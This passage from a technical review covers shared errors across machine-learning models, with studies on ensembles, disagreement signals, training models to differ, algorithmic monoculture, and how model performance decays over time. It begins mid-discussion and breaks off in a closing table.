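The evidence on post-training and architecture is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that overlap rises more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with a shared effect of post-training, though a change in the models' confidence could also contribute. They also studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Question difficulty explained little of the rise with accuracy, since overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, but it's still unclear how much of the overall level of overlap is due to difficulty.

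If training choices specific to each developer were the main cause of shared errors, models from different families should share far fewer errors than models from the same family. The evidence is mixed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a test in which 15 models judged whether claims were true. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to make the same judgments. With one type of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

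An exact formula shows why the change in correlation had so little effect. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ,

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of those claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Choosing a second model from another family can lose the benefit of the lower correlation if that model is slightly less accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25), so the overlap does not come only from how models phrase their replies.

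Other studies found an even smaller effect of model family. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs by their error correlations. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. That study compared few models, so its result is closer to a counterexample than a general finding.

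The test itself can create or exaggerate overlap in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Mistakes in the answer key can also create shared errors, because every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible cases. Removing these changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were a minor factor in their study. However, they could not separate the effect of shared knowledge from that of features of the questions.

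### Before and after the training cutoff

Nearly all these figures come from a fixed set of questions, so they measure how much error models share at one time, not whether that amount changes with conditions. A natural way to test for change is to compare shared errors on questions about events before and after a language model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Later events are new to the model, and the world may also have changed since the cutoff.

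In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared the errors of six language models using 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They asked four Claude models and two Qwen models for probabilities, without access to news or market prices. Half the questions were resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. For each pair of models, they correlated the squared errors on the questions that all six had answered.

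| Pairs of models | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both Claude | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Both Qwen | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The errors became more alike in the later period, but Li and colleagues point out that shared hedging could account for this. A model that knows little about an event will forecast close to the usual frequency of such events. Suppose one model always says 30% and another always says 40%. Their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.36 when the event happens, and 0.09 and 0.16 when it does not. The correlation between their squared errors is exactly 1, although neither model has made any mistake about a particular event. One of the study's decompositions supports this explanation by showing that Claude Opus's forecasts were worse in the later period at distinguishing events that happened from events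 that did not.

The dates also do not cleanly separate events covered by the models' training data from events that came after it. Qwen's training data end in October 2023, so both periods contain many events that were new to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, so its training data could include some events from the later period. Claude's training data could also have included outcomes from the earlier period that Qwen's did not, and the rise among mixed pairs may partly reflect the loss of that advantage.

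The models also did not become less accurate. The Claude models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.20 to 0.22 in the earlier period and 0.18 to 0.19 in the later one. The later questions were somewhat easier to forecast from the overall frequency of "yes" alone, which may have masked a loss of knowledge. The comparison therefore shows that the models' squared errors became more correlated, but not that their shared failures became more severe.

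*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that language models were clearly less accurate on Metaculus questions about events after their knowledge cutoff. For events before the cutoff, the researchers told the models to forecast as if they did not know the outcome. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on these questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24, which shows, independently of the models' answers, that the later questions were not much harder.

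The jump came in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and in January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models with different cutoffs may thus lose their knowledge of events at different times, which would make their errors less alike between those dates. But the study did not measure error correlation. Neither did *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that newer and more powerful versions of a model tended to lose accuracy faster on events after their release.

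A more direct test is to change the models' input and count joint failures before and after. Zinner did this with severely conflicting instructions, which multiplied joint failures by 4.3 (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner designed these instructions as a stress test, so the increase is weak evidence of how often something similar happens in ordinary use. Zinner also gave the models the same piece of false evidence, which had a much less certain effect. Shared error increased modestly in an older group of models, but the results for current models were compatible with no change.

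## What averaging, disagreement and deliberate diversity are worth after a shift

An organisation with several models can average their predictions, treat disagreement among them as a warning, or train them to differ. These methods work only to the extent that the models make different errors, and separately built image classifiers and language models make many of the same ones.

### Averaging

Economists' forecasts show how soon the benefit of averaging runs out. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used forecasts of economic growth and inflation up to 2023 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and now has about 40 participants. For each group size, they drew 30,000 random groups of forecasters, averaged the forecasts in each group, and compared the average's mean squared error with a single forecaster's. The table gives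 the results for one-quarter-ahead forecasts.

| | Error correlation | Error left with 5 forecasters | Error left with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.80 | 84.1% | 81.5% |
| Inflation | 0.58 | 66.4% | 60.8% |

Averaging an unlimited number of forecasters would still leave 80% of the error for growth and 58% for inflation. The correlation limits how much averaging can reduce the error, but it does not affect how quickly the gain from each added forecaster shrinks. Diebold and colleagues prove that, whatever the correlation, going from k forecasters to k + 1 reduces the error by 2/(k(k + 1)) times as much as going from one to two. Adding the eleventh forecaster reduces the error by less than 2% as much as adding the second. Five forecasters provide 80% of the possible gain, and ten provide 90%.

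Diebold and colleagues attribute the smaller gain for growth to a stronger consensus among forecasters, but their estimates suggest that the reason was a larger shared error. Averaging can remove at most a single forecaster's error multiplied by one minus the correlation. This product also measures how far apart the forecasts are. It comes to 3.7 squared percentage points for growth (18.56 × 0.20) and 1.5 for inflation (3.66 × 0.42), so the growth forecasts were further apart. Averaging removed a smaller share of the error for growth because the shared part was so large, about 14.9 against 2.1 for inflation. A break that adds to the shared error also reduces the share that averaging can remove.

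These figures combine quiet years with recessions, the high inflation of the 1970s and the pandemic. Diebold and colleagues suggest that the correlation might rise in downturns, but they leave that question to later research.

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) are more hopeful about ensembles, which are sets of models whose predictions are averaged or put to a vote. They argue that each member may rely on misleading features, but different members will rely on different ones, so the effects partly cancel. For the weather task in their dataset, they trained ten tree-based models on records from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, then tested them on the same climates and on snowy and polar ones from mid-May to early July. Averaging reduced the typical temperature error from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees in the familiar climates and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees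 in the new ones.

Averaging removed about 10% of the squared error in the familiar climates and 17% in the new ones. The models' errors were less alike in the new climates, as the claim predicts. But the ten models differed only in their random seeds, and predictions may vary more between seeds on unfamiliar inputs even without misleading features. The ensemble was still much less accurate in the new climates than a single model was in the familiar ones.

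*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) provides a more demanding test, using the line that relates image classifiers' accuracy on old data to their accuracy on new data. If averaging cancels misleading features, an ensemble should lie above this line, doing better on new images than a single network that is equally accurate on the old ones. The ensembles stayed on the line. Separate lines fitted to ensembles and single networks had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that combined four networks of different designs did no better relative to the line.

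An ensemble was still more accurate on new images than its members, but a single better network would have been too. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks had nearly the same error as one wider network. The two also tended to improve predictions on the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set.

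This evidence counts against the cancellation claim for neural networks on images, but it leaves the question open for tree-based models of the weather. Abe and colleagues also did not test cases like the tissue slides, where networks with the same score on familiar data performed very differently at a new hospital. Averaging could help more in such cases, because some of the networks still work.

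### Disagreement as an alarm

The argument for treating disagreement as a warning is that training makes an ensemble's members agree near the training examples but not far from them, so their predictions should spread out on unfamiliar inputs. They do spread out in simple problems with one or two input variables.

To test it on images, Abe and colleagues separated disagreement from the doubt that each network expresses by itself. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities,

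ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies animals as cats or dogs. If both networks give each animal a probability of 50%, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, all of it from the networks' individual uncertainty. If one network gives "cat" 90% and the other gives it 10%, the ensemble's uncertainty is still 0.5, but 0.32 comes from disagreement and only 0.18 from individual uncertainty.

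Abe and colleagues found that the networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images. But when the networks were equally uncertain about the original and shifted images, they disagreed by almost the same amount on both. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images because each was less certain about them, which a developer could have seen from one network.

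In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested disagreement between networks as an alarm for unfamiliar images. They trained five networks of the same design, treated images from 200 ImageNet categories as familiar, and assembled nine sets of unfamiliar images, including wildlife, textures and medical photographs. They set each alarm to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly and measured its false-positive rate on the other kind. The table gives averages over the nine sets.

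| Warning signal | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 78.8% |
| Uncertainty of one network | 62.1% |
| Uncertainty averaged over five networks | 57.5% |
| Energy score of one network | 47.7% |
| Energy score averaged over five networks | 43.4% |

The energy score is calculated from a network's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities. Switching to this score helped much more than adding four networks. The extra networks still helped when Xia and Bouganis averaged the networks' scores, because the networks made errors on different images. Averaging can help in this way even if disagreement is not a sign of unfamiliar data.

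Disagreement did so badly because members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. Most unfamiliar images made every network unsure, so the networks could disagree only a little, as with the two that both gave 50%. The exception was a set of images selected because they had fooled a trained network into making confident predictions. On those images, disagreement was the best signal. It may therefore be a useful supplement when single models are overconfident.

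Neither a fixed model's confidence nor its agreement with other models can detect a pure concept shift, because both depend only on the inputs.

### Training models to differ

Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the outcome equals both. One model uses x₁ as its prediction and another uses x₂, so both are perfect on that data. If the link between x₁ and the outcome then breaks, the second model will still work. This kind of diversity helps after a shift, but a method that compares predictions on the training data cannot detect it, because the two models' predictions there are identical. If such a method rewards differences, it can only push one of the models away from the right answer.

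Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, found this problem in existing methods and proposed rewarding different extrapolation instead. Their method looks at each model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the inputs raises the model's output fastest. Training then minimises

sum of the models' ordinary losses + λ × sum over pairs of the average of cos²(angle between their gradients)

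where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest when two models respond to the same change in the inputs and zero when their gradients are at right angles. In the example, one gradient points along x₁ and the other along x₂, so the penalty is zero and neither model has to give up any accuracy.

On artificial data with gaps between the groups of points, an older method that rewards different predictions moved the models' boundaries within the data but left them much the same in the gaps. When Ross and colleagues strengthened the reward, one of the two models did no better than random guessing. The gradient method produced boundaries that crossed the gaps in different directions.

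Ross and colleagues imitated covariate shift in real data by training on the half of each dataset closest to the centre and testing on the outer half. The scores below are the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one. The baseline is an ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting values.

| Dataset | Random starts | Gradient method | Error correlation, random starts | Error correlation, gradient method |
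|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar returns | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mushrooms | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Heart scans | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity prices | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The method reduced the error correlation on every dataset but clearly improved the score on only two. Another method, which rewards models for making different predictions on the training data, scored 0.72 on the heart scans, well below the plain ensemble. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer. Ross and colleagues also chose each method's settings using data from the outer half, which developers would not have before an unforeseen shift.

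Even if one model in an ensemble stays accurate after a shift, averaging its forecast with those of models that have failed brings in their errors. If one of two models is right and the other is 4 too high, the average is 2 too high. The developer needs outcomes from after the shift to find out which model to keep.

Rewarding differences between members' predictions often makes ensembles of large networks worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 ensembles with four methods that reward or penalise such differences (*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, 2023). Rewarding differences improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. The pattern was similar on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 test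 images.

Rewarding networks for differing can do harm because it also changes predictions that were already right. If three networks each give the correct answer a probability of 99%, they can differ substantially only if at least one of them gives it less. Making networks differ only where they are wrong would require knowing where that is. Large networks are right and confident on most images, so rewarding differences can harm them more than small ones. Forecasts of quantities are an exception, because one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. For these forecasts, Abe and colleagues found that rewarding differences could help even large networks.

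They did not test methods that act on gradients, so these results do not contradict those of Ross and colleagues. They compared more than 1,000 ensembles built from existing networks, some of which mixed different designs. Among ensembles whose members performed equally well on average, those that mixed designs did slightly better. Using stronger networks helped far more, even though the strongest networks made nearly identical predictions.

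### Several models from one dataset

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can produce k models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same case. Their example is someone who applies to k lenders, who gains little from the extra applications if all the lenders' models make the same mistake.

Let q be the probability that a model trained on a random sample is wrong about a particular applicant. If k lenders each trained a model on an independent sample, all k models would be wrong about that applicant with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.1 and three lenders, this probability is one in a thousand. If all three lenders used copies of one model, it would be one in ten.

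Cohen and colleagues prove that a single sample can come close to the first figure if the training method is replicable. A method has this property, at level ρ, if two runs with the same random seed but different samples give the same prediction for any particular case with probability at least 1 − ρ. This may seem the opposite of diversity, but it means that the prediction depends mainly on the seed. If most seeds lead to the right answer, each new seed is a largely separate chance of getting it. For any applicant with q below 1/2, training k times on one sample with new seeds gives

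probability that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for all but a share √ρ of possible samples. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and three models, the limit is 0.21³, or about 0.9%, and it holds for at least 99% of samples.

The guarantee requires a lot of data, because the amount a replicable method needs grows roughly as 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers who do not need replicability for other reasons to collect k times as much data and train each model on a separate part.

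No method can make up for information that is missing from the data. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and that a model can learn to accept this group only from examples of it. A sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group, in which case all the models may reject its members, however many models there are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600.

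The theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so none of its guarantees cover a change of regime. The argument about missing groups still applies, in its most extreme form, because cases that arise only under the new regime are missing from every old sample, however large it is and however the developer divides it.

### Whether sharing one model does harm

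In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms could rationally choose this arrangement and be collectively worse off. Raghavan later co-wrote a critique of the case against monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which describes the 2021 model before giving its objections.

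Two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Every algorithm is better than chance, and the firms' own algorithms make independent errors. Under some further assumptions, there is always a level of accuracy for the shared algorithm at which each firm prefers it, whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own algorithms.

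In a small example with the same structure, one strong candidate is worth 10 to a firm and two ordinary candidates are worth 5 each. An algorithm ranks the strong candidate first when it is right and last when it is wrong. Each firm's own algorithm is right 80% of the time, and the shared algorithm is right 90% of the time.

| Choice | Average value to each firm | Total | Strong candidate not hired |
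|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 7.40 | 14.80 | 4% |
| One uses the common algorithm | 7.70 for that firm, 7.20 for the other | 14.90 | 2% |
| Both use the common algorithm | 7.25 | 14.50 | 10% |

If the other firm uses its own algorithm, switching to the common one raises a firm's average from 7.40 to 7.70. If the other firm has already switched, following it raises the average from 7.20 to 7.25. So both switch, and both end up with 7.25, less than the 7.40 they started with. When the firms use their own algorithms, the strong candidate misses out only if both err, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, whereas a single error is enough when they share one.

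Hedden and Raghavan's first objection is that this advantage depends on the errors being independent. Hiring managers share prejudices, and separately built algorithms learn from overlapping data. In the example, if the errors of the firms' own algorithms have correlation r, both are wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16r. When r is above 0.375, this probability exceeds 10%, so the common algorithm misses the strong candidate less often. The average overlap between image networks on silhouettes and line drawings was above 0.375. A change in conditions that raises the error correlation could therefore remove the benefit of separate models when firms need it.

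Hedden and Raghavan's second objection is that firms will seek out independent information if it benefits them. They cite a result that when firms choose freely among shared and independent ways of ranking candidates, total welfare is at least half of the best possible. But this reasoning assumes firms know how accurate each option is, and just after a shift they know only how accurate each one used to be.

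Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared model can combine the information in separate ones. In their simulations, each firm had its own noisy estimate of the quality of 1,000 candidates. Firms that all used the average of these estimates made the best hires, followed closely by firms that each used their own, and then by firms that all used a single estimate. The noise was independent, so averaging removed most of it. If a shift put the same error into every estimate, averaging would not remove it. Pooling may also be impractical, as they acknowledge, because someone still has to collect the data and build the separate models.

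They respond to the common worry that monoculture shuts people out by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of candidates go without work under either system. This is consistent with the simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which many more applicants got no interview when firms used language models, because several firms can interview the same person. But a fixed number of jobs does not limit how many hires turn out badly. Suppose ten firms use algorithms that each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. On average one firm a year is affected, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. But all ten fail together one year in ten if they share an algorithm, compared with one year in ten billion if their algorithms fail independently. The 2021 result and the hiring simulations compare the average quality of hires, which does not capture this difference.

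Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who relies on that record may abandon it for good. If groups keep separate records, some of them are likely to continue using it. They prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society wrong about which option is better. They add that large platforms already experiment, and that even a few users who ignore the recommendations can supply the missing information.

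The quality of the two options never changes in the model, so it does not cover a shift in conditions. The problem could be worse after a shift, because an option that everyone had rightly abandoned might have become the better choice, and nobody would have recent data on it.

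## How fast performance decays when nothing changes abruptly

Models tend to lose accuracy as they age, even without an abrupt change. Judging the damage from an abrupt change requires knowing this background rate. In France, the error of the demand forecasts more than tripled within about a month of the 2020 lockdown. Slow change usually takes years to do comparable damage, if it ever does.

To measure decay, researchers train a model on data up to one date, leave it unchanged, and test it on data from many later dates. They then plot its error against its age, the time since it was last trained. They repeat this with other training dates because any single date may be unusual.

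### Separating age from a harder test period

A single later test cannot show how much of a fall in performance comes from age. As a rough approximation, for a model trained at date s and tested at date t,

score = ease(t) − loss(t − s)

Here, ease(t) is the score a newly trained model would get at date t, and loss(t − s) is how much lower a model scores when its age is t − s. If one model does worse at a later date, either term could be responsible. Comparing an old model with a newer one on the same test data cancels ease(t), so the difference in their scores reflects age.

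In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Trained on tweets from | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
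|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

All the older models scored about 10 points higher on the 2019 tweets than on the 2018 tweets, so the 2019 tweets were easier. This explains why the 2014 model's score rose by 10 points in four years. On the 2019 tweets, the 2014 model scored 2.2 points below the 2018 model, and that gap is a better estimate of how much its performance declined with age than the change in its own score.

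### Thirty-two datasets without abrupt changes

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested whether models become less accurate as they age, using 32 datasets that each ran for several years without an abrupt change in the outcome. The datasets covered temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the next-day closing share prices of 11 large companies. On every dataset they tried ridge regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, and each model initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

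They then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model at a random later age, up to half the length of the record. They measured

relative error = mean squared error at that age / mean squared error at training time

A relative error of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so the typical miss is about 41% larger.

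Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but they give no cut-off for this figure. They define an accurate model as one with a relative error below 2, but apply that definition only in a separate analysis of two datasets. They also describe a model as degrading when its median error stays low but the gap between its good and bad cases widens. Degradation was therefore common in these data, but the 91% doesn't measure how large it was. The combinations are also not independent, because airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and one slow change in air travel or the stock market could affect many of them.

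Some errors rose gradually, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. The errors for flight delays and hospital waits followed a yearly cycle, although the raw data had no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

A fixed model's expected error can change with age only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, partly from how differently models aged on the same dataset, that ageing is separate from drift in the data. Something in the data must have changed, and a check for abrupt changes in the outcome would miss a gradual change or a new relation between inputs and outcome. For example, a steadily rising share price eventually exceeds the range a random forest was trained on, and the forest's forecasts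 then stop rising.

Models can differ greatly in their sensitivity to gradual changes. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then failed, while ridge regression, trained and tested on the same data, stayed accurate. This is evidence that models don't always fail together, and anyone running both would have seen the difference. A large concept shift would have shown up in both models' errors, so the network's failure probably came from its own misfit.

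But such cases cannot have been very common. If 91% of the combinations degraded, only 11 or 12 did not, so all four models must have degraded on at least 20 of the 32 datasets. Vela and colleagues did not measure whether the four models made errors on the same individual cases.

### Decay in language tasks

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured decay on eight tasks. They further trained GPT-2, an early large language model, on labelled examples from one period at a time, then compared the resulting models on the same test data.

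The temporal degradation score is the average number of points a model loses per year between its training and test data. For each test period, every model's performance is compared with that of the model trained on the same period. The shortfall counts as negative if the model's training data are older than the test data and positive if they are newer. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these shortfalls, averaged over test periods.

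The score was 7.72 for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet and 5.46 for identifying which of three news organisations published an article, but only 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The type of text alone does not determine the rate of decay, since another task based on tweets, deciding whether a name referred to a person, place or organisation, scored 0.96.

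The score combines results on data newer and older than a model's training data, so it can misstate how fast a model in use will get worse. For someone who keeps using an old model, only the loss on newer data matters. On tweets from 2020, the model trained on 2015 data scored 29.6 points lower than the one trained on 2020 data, or 5.9 points per year. On tweets from 2015, the model trained on 2020 data scored 45.6 points lower than the one trained on 2015 data, or 9.1 points per year.

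The 2015 model's score fell 43 points, from 91.4 on tweets from 2015 to 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what random guessing would achieve. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the same 2020 tweets, 29.6 points higher than the 2015 model. The other 13.4 points of the fall came from the 2020 tweets being harder.

This task may involve an abrupt change rather than a slow one. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2017, and criticism of the president plausibly became a sign of a Democratic tweet instead of a Republican one. The data also went from more than two Republican tweets for each Democratic one in 2015 to the opposite by 2020. A yearly average spreads any abrupt change evenly over the whole period.

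Luu and colleagues also trained the language model on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fitting it to the labelled tweets from 2015. This raised its score on 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8, whereas using labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. The score was therefore low probably mainly because the relation between text and party had changed, not because the vocabulary was unfamiliar.

Agarwal and Nenkova asked whether performance deteriorates on tasks where the right answer does not depend on the date. They trained each model on data from one period and tested it on every later period. The table compares RoBERTa with a smaller network that had no pretraining. "Change with age" is how much a model's score changes, on average, from the first test period after its training period to later ones. "Gain from newer data" is the average improvement over a model trained on the oldest period,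 measured on the same test data.

| Task | RoBERTa: change with age | RoBERTa: gain from newer data | No pretraining: change with age | No pretraining: gain from newer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–19 | +3.2 | 1.4 | −6.6 | 6.4 |
| Capital letters in news text, 1987–2004 | −1.1 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Sentiment of product reviews, 2001–18 | +2.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 9.0 |
| Section of newspaper articles, 1987–2004 | −3.7 | 5.8 | −5.7 | 16.7 |

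RoBERTa deteriorated significantly on only one task, newspaper sections, and improved significantly on product reviews. The network without pretraining deteriorated significantly on every task except product reviews. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that deterioration is not always a concern for pretrained models. But newer training data helped RoBERTa on all four tasks, so the versions trained on older data performed worse than they could have. This gap did not show up as deterioration on tweets and reviews because the test periods became easier.

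RoBERTa's pretraining text also came partly from the same years as the test data, which could have kept its performance from declining over time, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. On product reviews, models built on two older sets of word representations also improved, even on reviews written after those representations were made. RoBERTa also got worse on newspaper sections despite the overlap.

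### A benchmark selected for large drops

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents six tasks in which conditions change gradually, including classifying portraits, satellite images and hospital records. The researchers trained models on the earlier years of each dataset and tested them on the later ones. Scores fell by 4.0 to 18.5 points. The average fall was 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score, somewhat less than the 20% given in the paper's summary.

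These falls are larger than a typical dataset would show, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with substantial drops and split each one at the date that gave the largest performance gap between earlier and later years.

To check whether the later years were simply harder, the researchers trained a second model on data from all years and tested it on the same later data. It did better than the model trained only on earlier years on five of the six tasks. The exception was predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 15 days, where the second model was 57.2% accurate and the first was 61.3% accurate, so there is no sign that the first model's age caused its 11.7-point fall on that task.

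Decay was not always steady. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 were more accurate on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Yao and colleagues also tried twelve other training methods, including some designed to find relations that stay constant over time, but none was consistently better than ordinary training.

### Whether developers can project slow drift forward

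In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether gradual change is predictable enough for a developer to correct a model in advance. They used news articles from 2012 to 2016 and four of the Wild-Time datasets. For news, they measured performance by perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. A news-summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later articles than a model updated every month.

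They saved each updated version of a model and tried to estimate the next from the previous ones. One method continues the latest change in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training:

estimated parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous)

With α = 1, the next change repeats the last one in full. For news summarisation, the latest change was a poor guide to the next. Madaan and colleagues found the best α for each month using future data, which a real developer would not have. The best α fluctuated from month to month and was often below 1 or even negative. A negative α means that the best adjustment was back towards the older version.

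No method consistently beat using the latest model. On classifying research papers by subject over the next six years, the latest model averaged 47.3% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for an average of past versions and 40.7% for the extrapolated model. Shrinking all the latest model's parameters by a few percent helped slightly on news but made almost no difference on the Wild-Time datasets. Madaan and colleagues argue that any better method would need explicit assumptions about how the process generating the data will change.

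### Whether different architectures decline in parallel

Holzinger and Colletti tested 21 models on the yearbook portraits and found that different architectures lost accuracy at different rates with age. The best convolutional networks had among the largest drops, from about 93% to 79%. The smallest fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are near each other, lost only 7 points, and pretrained image models whose internal features stayed fixed lost 8 to 10.

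The curves started far apart, drew together and eventually crossed. Holzinger and Colletti argue that this happened because the features that make a model most accurate in its own period are also the first to go out of date.

More accurate models lose more points partly because they start further above the 50% accuracy that guessing gives on this task. The largest convolutional network fell from 42.7 points above guessing to 29.0, losing 32% of its advantage. The smallest fully connected network fell from 19.4 to 12.3, losing 37%. The pretrained model with the smallest loss in points lost half its advantage. The largest convolutional network was still the most accurate of the 21 on later portraits, so its fast decay was no reason to avoid it.

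Results for the longest gaps between training and testing are also misleading. Only models trained on the earliest portraits can be tested a century later, and there were very few of those portraits. Models trained on portraits up to 1905 scored between 40% and 70% even on portraits from that year. They had hardly learned the task, so their near-chance accuracy on later portraits is weak evidence of decay over time.

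Results from individual training dates show that the change in accuracy after training depends heavily on the period. The table gives the change in accuracy from the last training year to the average of all later years.

| Type of model | Trained up to 1944 | Trained up to 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | −16.7 | +5.3 |
| Residual (convolutional with shortcut connections) | −16.2 | +1.4 |
| Fully connected | −12.4 | +4.8 |
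| Vision transformer | −20.3 | +5.9 |
| Pretrained with fixed features | −21.4 | +4.4 |

After 1944 the pretrained models lost the most accuracy, despite their overall reputation for stability. After 1978 every type did better on later portraits, probably because those from 1978 were unusually hard to classify. Accuracy changed in the same direction for all five types both times, but by different amounts. We would expect this if changes in the portraits affected every model and each type also made errors of its own. But these are average accuracies, so they cannot show whether the models failed on the same portraits.

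On two text tasks, the curves were closer to parallel. In sorting research papers by subject, models with four different architectures lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points, but they all used the same fixed language model to process the papers, which would tend to make their performance decline similarly. In predicting product ratings, recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, started with lower errors than simple networks that ignored word order. When trained only on reviews from early 2014, the recurrent networks had higher errors on later reviews (1.10 compared with 0.99), but their errors remained lower when the training data ran to 2017 or later.

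### Losses by task

The first column of losses below shows how far a model's score fell between its first test and a test on later data. The second shows how far it scored below a model whose training data included newer examples, with both tested on the later data. Accuracy, F1 and AUC (the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one) are in points out of 100. Rouge-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary.

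| Task and measure | Time span | Fall in own score | Shortfall against newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet, F1 | 2015 to 2020 | 43.0 | 29.6 | Luu and colleagues |
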